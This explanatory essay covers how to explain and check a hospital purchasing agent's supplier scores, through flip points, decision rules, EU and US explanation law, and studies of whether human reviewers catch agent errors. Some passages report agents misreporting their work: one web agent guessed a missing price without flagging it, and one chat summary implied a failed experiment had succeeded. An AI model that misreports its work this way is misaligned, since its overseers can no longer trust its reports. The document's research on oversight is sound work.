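For other formulas, a score's effect can depend on the order in which the scores are switched, and the Shapley value averages over those orders. Suppose the hospital used the weighted geometric mean, under which B leads A by 0.57 to 0.50. Switching from A's fault score to B's lowers the total by 0.15 if it comes first and by 0.23 if it comes last, because the loss is larger once the other scores are high. The Shapley value of −0.19 divides the credit fairly, but the officer can't read it as the effect of any particular change in the fault rate.

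A fixed limit makes a list of contributions more misleading. If the hospital excluded every pump with more than five faults, B would be rejected at any price, but the list would still show price adding 0.18 to its total. The explanation should then give only the limit as the reason.

Even exact contributions don't show how close the result is or what would reverse it. Price contributes 0.18 to B's lead over A, but B would lose that lead if its price rose by only €134.

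### Flip points

A flip point is the value of a weight or a piece of data at which a different option wins. The reader can understand it without knowing how the formula works.

Suppose safety's weight is *w* and the other two weights share the rest in their present proportion of 3 to 2. Price then has a weight of 0.6(1 − *w*) and delivery 0.4(1 − *w*), and B's lead over A is

−0.4*w* + 0.6 × 0.6(1 − *w*) + 0.2 × 0.4(1 − *w*) = 0.44 − 0.84*w*.

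The lead reaches zero at *w* = 0.524, so A would win if safety counted only slightly more than it does now. "About 0.52" is precise enough, because the exact value depends on which criterion loses the weight that safety gains. The flip point is 0.520 if only price loses weight and 0.533 if only delivery does.

Few officers could decide whether safety deserves a weight of 0.50 or 0.52, but the flip point is easier to judge in euros. The present weights imply that avoiding one fault per 1,000 device-years is worth €333 per pump. A wins if it is worth more than about €367.

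Flip points in the data are more useful at this stage. A would win if B had more than 6.4 faults, cost more than €1,533 or took more than six weeks to deliver, with B's other figures unchanged. The officer can check the fault register and ask B to guarantee the price and delivery date. A public hospital that has published its weights can't change them after seeing the offers, so a flip point in the weights mainly shows the officer that the result is fragile and helps the hospital reconsider the weights before its next purchase.

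### Reporting a lead of 0.02

The usual chance variation in B's fault count moves its total by about 0.06, which is three times its lead, before allowing for any chance variation in A's count. Showing the totals to two decimals therefore makes the lead look more reliable than it is.

Rounding both totals to 0.6 would reflect their precision but hide which supplier the formula selects. Giving the difference as a percentage would be worse, because the zero point of each scale is a choice, which makes ratios of totals meaningless. B's total is 3% higher than A's, but if the fault scale ran to 20 instead of 10, the same offers would score 0.75 and 0.63, and B's total would be 19% higher. Calling B "60% suitable" is meaningless for the same reason.

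The hospital could also report how often B wins when the weights vary. Within the ranges its staff accept, B beats A under 63% of the possible weightings. This percentage is calculated as if every permitted weighting were equally likely, which nobody has claimed, and it doesn't account for errors in the data. An officer will probably misread it as a 63% chance that B is the better buy.

It is better to describe the closeness in words and leave the number in the table. The officer should read that the figures can't separate A from B, that the formula ranks B first, and which single check could most easily change that ranking.

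### If-then rules

A program can explain a score by stating conditions instead of giving more numbers. *An Explainable and Interpretable Composite Indicator Based on Decision Rules* (Corrente, Greco and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that derives if-then rules from cases that someone has already scored or classified. An "at least" rule sets a minimum for the result, and an "at most" rule sets a maximum. The rules contain thresholds on the criteria but no weights.

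Corrente and colleagues first discuss the Glasgow Coma Scale, which doctors use to judge how conscious a patient is after a brain injury. The scale adds codes for eye opening (1 to 4), speech (1 to 5) and movement (1 to 6). A total of 13 to 15 means a mild injury, 9 to 12 a moderate one and 8 or less a severe one. They object that the total doesn't show why a patient belongs to a class, and that a point gained on one test cancels a point lost on another.

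They invented 21 patients, classified them by the scale and derived all 17 rules that fit. A new patient opens their eyes only in response to pain (2), speaks in a confused way (4) and can locate a source of pain (5). Two of the rules are enough to classify this patient:

- if speech is at least "inappropriate words" and movement at least "abnormal flexion", the injury is moderate or milder;
- if the eyes open at best in response to sounds and speech is at best confused, the injury is moderate or more severe.

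Together they give "moderate", which agrees with the total of 11. A nurse can check both rules at the bedside without adding anything up.

However, the patient fits five of the 17 rules, and the method doesn't determine which of them is the real reason. The problem grows with the number of cases. For the United Nations' Human Development Index, which covers 193 countries, the method produced 173 rules, and even the smallest set that explained every classification had 31. The Netherlands satisfies six rules that each place it in the top class. One is based on schooling and income, another on life expectancy and schooling, and a third on life expectancy and income. Corrente and colleagues show readers only the rules that their case satisfies, which shortens the list, but someone can still pick the most flattering reason.

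Rules can also contradict one another. In an example about hotel sites, one rule gives a location a score of at least 75 because it is good for recruitment, while another gives it at most 41.67 because of its poor image. Corrente and colleagues propose a procedure that selects a set of rules that don't conflict.

Both rules above also have exceptions, because they describe the 21 invented patients and not the scale itself. A patient with codes of 2, 3 and 3 satisfies the first rule, but the total is 8, which is severe. A patient with codes of 3, 4 and 6 satisfies the second, but the total is 13, which is mild. Neither combination occurred among the 21 patients. The scale has only 120 possible combinations, so a program could derive rules without exceptions from all of them. But it would then need 18 rules just to establish that an injury is no worse than moderate, which is more complicated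 than adding up three codes.

Rules therefore work best for a purchase when the program derives them from the formula. For example, any offer with at most six faults, a price of at most €1,400 and delivery within five weeks beats A. The worst offer that meets these limits scores 0.59, still more than A, and any improvement raises the score, so the rule has no exceptions. It explains why B wins but doesn't show how narrowly.

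### What EU law accepts as an explanation

Courts and regulators have had to decide which of these forms people are entitled to, mostly in disputes about credit. The leading European case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. When she asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet sent her a score suggesting that her credit was very good and told her it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting".

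The Court held that data-protection law entitles her to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. A complex formula or a description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. She must be able to understand which of her data the firm used. The Court added that the judges in Vienna could decide it is enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which amounts to giving her flip points.

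An expert appointed in Vienna had asked for much more, including the formula, the value CK received for each factor, and the scores the same rule produced in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check the account. The Court did not adopt this list, but it required the firm to explain how the actual assessment reached its result, because that result differed from the "equal weighting" score. A clear explanation is therefore not enough if it describes a calculation that didn't decide the case, so faithfulness is a legal requirement as well as a technical one.

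This right, like the AI Act's separate right to an explanation, doesn't help supplier A. It protects individuals against decisions based solely on automated processing of their data, whereas A is a company and an officer approves the purchase. A hospital could still adopt the Court's standard, but not its suggestion of explaining how different data would have changed the result. If the hospital tells A that a price cut of €133 would have produced a tie, A can work out B's total, and from that B's confidential price.

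The Court faced a similar conflict over trade secrets. A firm that wants to withhold protected information must give it to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. A country may not impose a blanket ban on access to trade secrets. For the pumps, an auditor could similarly check the full comparison and confirm to A that the hospital had applied its formula correctly.

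### The reasons that US lenders must give

American law requires less explanation of the method and focuses on the reasons for each refusal. A lender that turns down an application must state the specific principal reasons. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's guidance, *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), quotes the regulation's rule that telling applicants they failed to reach a qualifying score is insufficient. An explanation such as "A lost because it scored 0.58" would therefore not meet this standard.

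The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to describe factors that the lender actually scored, and the lender may not leave out any principal reason. According to the commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that the period was too short.

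The commentary also accepts two different baselines. The lender may look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who only just passed, or below the average of all applicants. These can give different answers, as with this invented applicant:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 25 | 45 |
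| Length of residence | 10 | 25 | 20 |
| Payment record | 30 | 40 | 45 |

The applicant's largest shortfall is 15 points for length of residence when compared with people who just passed, and 25 points for income when compared with all applicants. The lender may lawfully give either as the first reason, and the applicant won't learn which baseline it used. The comparison with people who just passed is more useful to someone who wants to qualify next time, because it measures the distance to the pass mark.

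Two other parts of the commentary apply directly to agents. If a single fact, such as a bankruptcy, leads to automatic refusal, the lender must disclose that fact. If the decision has several stages, the reasons must come from the stage the applicant failed. An agent that dropped a fourth pump supplier because its offer was unreadable should therefore give that as the reason, even if a later stage would have rejected the offer on price.

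The CFPB's 2022 circular confirmed that lenders may not use a model so complex that they can't state accurate reasons, and warned that they must be able to validate any explanation that only approximates the model. A second circular, CFPB (2023), barred lenders from relying on a reason in a sample form that wasn't the real one. The bureau withdrew both in May 2025 as part of a general review, but noted that the withdrawal was "not necessarily final" (Federal Register, 2025). On 5 May 2026 it issued a new circular, 2026-03, according to *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026), a trade-press column. By that account, the new circular again makes lenders that use complex algorithms responsible for giving specific, accurate reasons. That duty comes from the statute and the regulation, so it applied throughout.

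The bureau amended the regulation itself in April 2026. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the main changes end liability for practices that have discriminatory effects without discriminatory intent, and narrow the rules on discouraging applicants and on special credit programmes. None of the changes it lists concerns the reasons for refusal. The amendments took effect on 21 July 2026 (GAO, *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, 2026).

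Colorado is going further by requiring banks, from 1 January 2027, to disclose their use of AI in decisions that affect customers, show people all the data that AI used to refuse them a loan or account, and let them correct errors (Crosman, 2026, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*). The state's implementing rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection (PYMNTS, 2026, *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*). Access to the data would have exposed a wrong figure that a list of reasons such as "income" could conceal.

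### One page for the approving officer

The page below assumes a public hospital that published its weights in advance. It goes on top of the two score tables, with each figure linked to the passage it came from.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What does the agent recommend? | Supplier B, by a margin too small to be reliable. B has the most faults of the three suppliers, three times as many as A. |
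| Why B and not A? | B is €1,200 cheaper per pump and delivers four weeks sooner, which counts as another €267. Its extra faults count as €1,333 against it. That leaves B about €133 ahead. |
| What would put A first? | Any one of these: B's true fault rate is above 6.4 instead of 6, its price rises above €1,533, or it takes more than six weeks to deliver. |
| How reliable are the figures? | B reported 24 faults over 4,000 device-years. Chance alone could easily account for the difference between 6 and 6.4. Nobody outside the company has checked the count. |
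| Who decided what counts? | The purchasing committee set the weights before any offers arrived. They value avoiding one fault per 1,000 device-years at €333 per pump. Above about €367, A would win. |
| Did the agent leave anyone out? | No. Three offers arrived, and the agent scored all three. C came last with 0.55. |
| What should I do before signing? | Ask B for its fault register and have someone check the count. You can approve the order, refuse it or send it back. |

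The first row gives B's weakness because an officer who reads only one row should still see it. The euro amounts replace the weighted differences, which few officers could judge. The scores remain in the tables underneath.

The page omits the comparison with the average supplier, since the hospital can't buy an average pump. It has no if-then rules, because the three flip points serve the same purpose and also show how close the result is. It leaves out the agent's own account of its reasons, which the scoring program never used. It gives no probability that B is the better choice, because the hospital would need the device-years behind A's fault rate to begin calculating one. The model version, the hashes and the full trace are for the auditor.

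The flip points show the effect of changing one figure at a time, which could mislead the officer because small changes can add up. If B charged €75 more and delivered a week late, A would come first, although neither change alone would be enough. A page that listed every such combination would be unreadable, so the officer needs a way to enter different figures and see the new totals.

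## Testing whether reviewers decide better

An officer may read a page that is accurate, complete and easy to follow and still sign a bad order. Inspecting the page can't show whether this happens, so the hospital has to give the page to purchasing officers, include some recommendations it knows are wrong, and see what the officers do.

### What to measure

The tester has the agent score sets of offers, then plants errors in some of the results. Officers approve or reject each recommendation. The tester records how many planted errors they catch, how many sound recommendations they reject, how long they take, and how confident they are in each decision.

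The first two figures should be read together, because an officer who rejects everything catches every error. Suppose that one purchase in ten contains an error. With the old display, officers catch 40% of the errors and reject 10% of the sound recommendations. A new page raises these figures to 70% and 30%. In 100 purchases, officers then catch three more errors (seven instead of four) but reject 18 more sound recommendations (27 instead of nine). Each of those rejections leads to a needless check, so the page is an improvement only if missing one error is worse than making six needless checks.

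Satisfaction is worth recording but can't replace these measures, because people may like an explanation that is unfaithful to the trace.

### Operators of unmanned vehicles

Much of the early evidence on agents comes from military research. In 2014 Jessie Chen and colleagues proposed the situation awareness-based agent transparency model, which sorts what an agent should show its operator into three levels. Level 1 covers what the agent is doing, including its goals and plans. Level 2 covers its reasoning and the constraints it considered. Level 3 covers what it expects to happen, including the chance of failure and any uncertainty. For the pumps, the three levels would show the recommendation of B, the comparison with A, and the range of faults to expect.

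*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency* (Bhaskara, 2017) reviewed the five studies that varied these levels. In one, participants directed unmanned vehicles and chose between two plans, one of which the agent recommended. They accepted good recommendations about 76% of the time when they saw only the plan, 87% when they also saw the agent's reasoning, and 89% when the display also showed uncertainty information.

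*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), a review of three research programmes based on the model, reports that participants in that study were also best at telling good recommendations from bad ones when they had the fullest display, and that they took no longer. This matters because people could accept good advice out of obedience as well as understanding. A follow-up again found the best performance with the fullest display, but this time people needed more time to read it.

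Other experiments in the same review found that extra detail could do harm. Participants guided a convoy while an agent called RoboLeader suggested route changes. When its messages gave a reason, such as dense fog ahead, participants were less complacent and chose better routes than when it gave none. When the messages also gave the age of the report ("1 hour"), participants did only about as well as they had without reasons, but reported more trust. They may not have known how to interpret the number. In a second experiment, where participants had information about both routes, the reasons mainly hurt people who had described themselves as prone to complacency.

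Bhaskara concluded that the studies didn't settle how much or what kind of information to show. The RoboLeader result is a reason to keep raw details that need interpreting off the officer's page. For example, "B's report is two years old, so ask for a new one" is more useful than the date alone.

### Seeing the formula and checking the answer

The best-known experiments on visible formulas also predate today's agents. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a weighted sum much like the pump score. In the main comparisons, everyone saw the same apartments and the same predicted prices. The displays differed only in whether they showed the formula or just its result, and in whether the formula used two features or eight.

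People who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing what it would predict, so they had understood it. But they followed it no more closely than people who saw only the predictions of the eight-feature formula. Following it more closely would have improved their estimates of ordinary apartments.

The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it greatly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. People who could see the formula corrected this error less than people who couldn't. The second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result.

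In the third experiment, people wrote down their own estimates before they learned that a model existed, and the difference disappeared. In the fourth, it returned when people got no warning about the apartment. Warning them that it had an unusual combination of rooms improved their corrections and left no significant difference between the displays. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the visible formula overloaded people with information, so they overlooked that the apartment was unusual.

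The participants were members of the public doing a short online task, and an experienced purchasing officer might do better. But the officer's page, like the participants' displays, surrounds a few important facts with numbers. The experiments support putting B's high fault rate in the first row and the score tables underneath. They also show why a test should include a group that gets no score. On another unusual apartment, people with the model's help made worse estimates than people without it, and comparing displays alone would not have revealed this.

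*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only if it lets the person check the answer more easily than they could work it out, which would explain why so many explanations fail. For example, an AI system that claims a maze has a way out can draw the path, which anyone can check in seconds. A list of the features that influenced a prediction doesn't give the reader a way to check whether the prediction is right.

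Fok and Weld sorted 29 tasks from published experiments by whether the explanation let people check the AI's recommendation. In all five tasks where it did, people with AI help did better than either people or the AI alone. The explanations gave no clear benefit in the other 24. In three of those, people with AI help also did better than either alone, but they did so even when they saw only the recommendation and a confidence score. Fok and Weld did the sorting themselves after the results were published, so the pattern supports their theory but doesn't independently test it.

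In a variant of Fok and Weld's maze example, the question is which of three exits is nearest. Seeing a path to the recommended exit does little to show that it is the nearest, and they predict that people would need to see the shortest path to each exit. A purchase also requires comparing options, so an officer who sees only the evidence for B can't tell whether B is the best choice, however good that evidence is.

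The officer can check the figure of six faults against B's report, but no document can prove that avoiding a fault is worth €333, because that weight is a judgment. Researchers running a trial should therefore plant errors only in facts, calculations and procedure, and leave the weights to the people responsible for them.

A broader review gives reason for caution about any display. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than people alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

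### Reviewing long agent runs

Unlike an apartment price, which comes from one formula, an agent's result may come from hundreds of steps. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check an agent's work, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and logs its steps in text and screenshots.

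In the first study, participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the youth price, so it estimated one, and only three participants noticed.

The second study compared three summaries of finished runs. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a text that cited screenshots, and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions. These percentages are not a fair comparison because each summary came with different tasks. The participants' written reasons are more informative, since people who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process seemed reasonable. A sensible plan can still fail at one step, and reviewers can't see that failure in an outline of the plan.

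For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a new interface that marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted, listed the agent's assumptions, and linked both to the log. Each participant judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary log, and half of the answers were wrong. The counts below are calculated from the paper's accuracy and confidence averages.

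| | Ordinary log | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time to catch an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence in right answers accepted (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence in wrong answers accepted (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, but only because participants no longer rejected two right answers. They caught errors faster, but did not catch more of them. More worryingly, low confidence was no longer a useful warning of errors with the new interface. With the ordinary log, participants were less sure of the wrong answers they accepted than of the right ones.

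The check marks may be partly to blame. The researchers prepared them by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement got a green check mark even if the agent had wrongly recorded it as met. On the officer's page, a check mark should appear only where a person or an independent program has verified the figure against its source.

With 24 wrong answers per display, the study could have missed a real change of more than 20 percentage points in either direction. Participants could also search the web and redo the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the displays. The study suggests that a clearer interface can raise confidence without helping people catch more errors, but it does not show that such interfaces never help.

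Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested *Atlas*, a display for much longer runs. It draws a run as a tree, with branches for the directions the agent pursued, postponed or ruled out. Fourteen researchers each reviewed two runs on their own research questions, one with Atlas and one with a chat log and a file viewer. The runs lasted 84 minutes on average and produced about 170 items each, such as papers, hypotheses and experiments.

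The median rating for how clearly participants could see the agent's decisions rose from 3.8 to 6.0 with Atlas, and their median workload fell from 12.0 to 8.8 on a 20-point scale. The chat log contained the same abandoned directions, but people had trouble finding them. Six participants then used Atlas for about a week. One discovered from the tree that an experiment had failed to obtain its intended dataset, although the chat summary had suggested that the experiment ran successfully.

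These are ratings and one anecdote, and Suh and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence doesn't show that reviewers checked more accurately. The participants in the other study also became more confident without catching more errors. Still, Atlas makes a good case for giving a dropped supplier its own visible entry, since a reviewer may never find the same fact in a long log.

### Scores linked to passages in grant applications

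The system most like the pump agent's full design drafts reviews of grant applications to a foundation that funds nonprofit organisations. Varapaev, Chetvergov and colleagues (2026), who describe it in *SAGE*, divided the foundation's eight criteria into 37 subcriteria and 228 specific checks, such as whether the budget matches the planned activities.

For each subcriterion, SAGE selects the parts of the application that should contain the evidence and passes them to a language model. The model fills in a fixed form for each check, with a score, the evidence, strengths, weaknesses, a recommendation and its confidence. If a document is missing, the model should record that in the form instead of guessing. Ordinary code then combines the scores into a weighted average for each criterion. The reviewer can trace a criterion score back to the checks and the application, correct the evidence, reject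 a claim or change the score.

Varapaev and colleagues compared SAGE with human reviewers twice, using the same 35 applications. The first comparison used 105 reviews from the original competition, written by people who had never seen SAGE. Agreement on the total scores was 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, with larger disagreements counting more. SAGE's scores were also 0.57 points higher on a five-point scale.

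For the second comparison, the foundation's reviewers read SAGE's drafts and then scored the applications again, criterion by criterion. Agreement was 0.58. The two overall figures aren't comparable, because one measures agreement on totals and the other on criterion scores. The results for individual criteria allow a closer comparison. The table leaves out two criteria that had fewer than ten scores in the second round.

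| Criterion | Agreement with original reviews | Agreement after reviewers saw SAGE's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Justification of the practice | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| Logical consistency | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Focus on results | 0.34 | 0.67 |
| Budget | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| Organisational capacity | 0.02 | 0.55 |
| Practical experience | 0.03 | 0.46 |

Agreement rose on all six. The drafts may have drawn reviewers' attention to evidence they would have missed. They may also have caused anchoring, in which people shift their judgement towards a number they have already seen. If a reviewer would have given a budget 2 points, sees a draft score of 4 and settles on 3, the disagreement halves even if the draft was wrong. The second round also differed in other ways, since the foundation set it up specifically to collect scores by criterion. Varapaev and colleagues acknowledge that seeing the drafts may have affected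 the results.

Anchoring also complicates the comparison between SAGE and a simpler system, which gave the model one whole criterion at a time. The simpler system reached only 0.33 against the second set of scores, but reviewers had seen SAGE's drafts and not the simpler system's, so any anchoring would favour SAGE. It would be fairer to compare both systems against the original reviews.

Some evidence suggests that reviewers didn't just copy the drafts. A language model extracted 1,584 claims from the drafts and compared each with the reviewer's comments. It classed 51% as confirmed, 19% as disputed and 30% as not mentioned. Nobody checked this matching systematically by hand, and reviewers may not have checked the claims they didn't mention.

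A trial could measure anchoring directly by planting wrong scores in some drafts. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used a suitable measure, called the weight of advice:

|*u*<sub>2</sub> − *u*<sub>1</sub>| / |*m* − *u*<sub>1</sub>|,

where *u*<sub>1</sub> is the person's first estimate, *u*<sub>2</sub> the final one and *m* the machine's. It is 0 if the person ignores the machine and 1 if the person adopts its figure. The reviewer who moves from 2 to 3 after seeing a 4 has a weight of advice of 0.5. Good reviewers should have a high value for sound drafts and a low one for drafts with planted errors. If the two values are the same, the reviewers aren't using the linked evidence to tell good drafts from bad.

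Varapaev and colleagues also read the comments classed as disputes and found five recurring problems. SAGE used evidence that belonged to another criterion, drew conclusions from documents it didn't have, misread numbers, gave credit for good intentions, and overlooked relevant attachments. These are good errors to plant when testing reviewers, because a real system made them.

### A score in daily use

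Experiments last about an hour, and participants know they are being watched. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provides evidence from ordinary work. In 2016 it began scoring calls to its child-welfare hotline from 1 to 20. The score uses administrative records to estimate how likely a child is to come to the agency's attention again or enter foster care. Staff use it to help decide whether to investigate. The highest scores lead to an investigation unless a supervisor approves an exception.

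For a time, a software fault made the program miscalculate some inputs and show staff wrong scores, which gave researchers an unplanned test. In 2020 Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova reported that the score had changed staff's decisions in general, but that staff were less likely to follow it when it was wrong. This was true even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it, probably because they had other information, including the caller's account and the family's records.

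In 2022 Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues examined four years of decisions and found that acting on the score alone would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the shares of Black and white children investigated. Staff's actual decisions reduced the gap to nine points. This doesn't prove that each override was right, because there is no record of what would have happened to a child had staff decided differently. In related interviews, Anna Kawakami and colleagues found that staff knew little about how the score worked and felt pressure from the organisation to agree with it.

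Allegheny therefore shows that people do not always follow a score. Its staff resisted wrong scores despite getting little explanation of them, apparently because they had independent evidence and some authority to disagree. An officer who sees only the agent's summary has less evidence with which to judge it.

### A trial for the pump agent

The hospital should randomly assign purchasing officers to four displays: the offers and source documents with no score, the totals alone, the full page, and the full page after the officer has ranked the suppliers. The offers and the agent's recommendations must be the same throughout, so that only the display differs. About half of the cases contain an error, such as one of these:

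| Planted error | What counts as catching it |
|---|---|
| The table gives B two faults, but B's report gives six | The officer names the wrong figure |
| The table gives B's price as €1,400, but its offer gives €1,600 | The officer names the wrong figure and sees that A now leads |
| The agent dropped a readable offer from a fourth supplier | The officer finds the offer in the purchasing mailbox |
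| A counts only faults that stopped an infusion, while B counts every alarm | The officer asks for comparable counts |

Officers must identify the error, because someone who rejects recommendations at random will also reject some bad ones. Officers who see no score can't catch errors in the agent's table, so the tester compares all four groups by how often they choose the supplier that the correct figures favour.

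The original offers from A, B and C need a different standard, because the figures can't show whether A or B is better. Fok and Weld distinguish between judging reliance by how a decision turned out and judging it by what the person could reasonably expect beforehand, and they prefer the second. By that standard, an officer who asks for B's fault register has done well, even if B's pumps later prove unreliable.

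A reasonable pass would require all of the following:

- officers using the full page catch at least nine in ten planted errors within 30 minutes;
- they reject no more than one in ten sound recommendations;
- they choose the right supplier more often than officers without the score, and more often than the agent alone;
- they are less confident when they are wrong than when they are right.

The hospital should set these limits before the trial. If officers who see a score decide no better than the agent alone, their approval adds no protection. If they decide no better than officers who don't see one, the agent may still save time, but the hospital can't claim that it improves decisions.

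Small trials leave a lot of uncertainty. If 18 of 20 officers find an error, the true rate could still be as low as 68%. To be reasonably sure that it is above 90%, the hospital would need 29 officers in a row to find the error. To reliably detect a rise from 50% to 70% in the share of errors found, a trial comparing displays needs about 93 planted errors per display, and more if each officer judges several cases. Hospitals that use the same agent could run the trial together.

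People also look harder when they expect half the cases to be wrong, so after the trial the hospital should occasionally plant an error in routine work, with a safeguard that stops the order before it reaches a supplier. The hospital should tell officers that it plants errors, but not when it will do so.

### When reviewers follow the score anyway

If officers approve whatever the agent recommends, more explanation is unlikely to help and may make them more confident. The most promising first change is to have each officer read the nine figures, rank the three suppliers and write down any doubts before the software shows the total scores. The price experiments support this indirectly, since the harm from a visible formula disappeared when people made their own estimates first.

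The software can also warn about specific problems, such as a fault rate three times as high as a rival's or a report more than a year old. Warnings should be rare enough that officers still read them. Alternatively, the software can leave out the recommendation and show the evidence for and against each supplier. Fok and Weld suggest this to keep people thinking, but note that such methods take more time and effort.

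Sometimes the cause lies outside the display. If rejecting a recommendation takes a two-page form and a meeting while approving it takes one click, officers will approve. The hospital should make approving and rejecting equally easy, give officers time to check, and not treat a high rate of agreement with the agent as a sign of good work.

If officers still miss the planted errors after these changes, the hospital should stop counting their signature as a safeguard. A program can compare the figures with the source passages and block any offer above the fault limit. For large orders, a second person can choose a supplier from the original offers without seeing the score. The order then goes ahead only if the two choices match or someone has resolved the difference.
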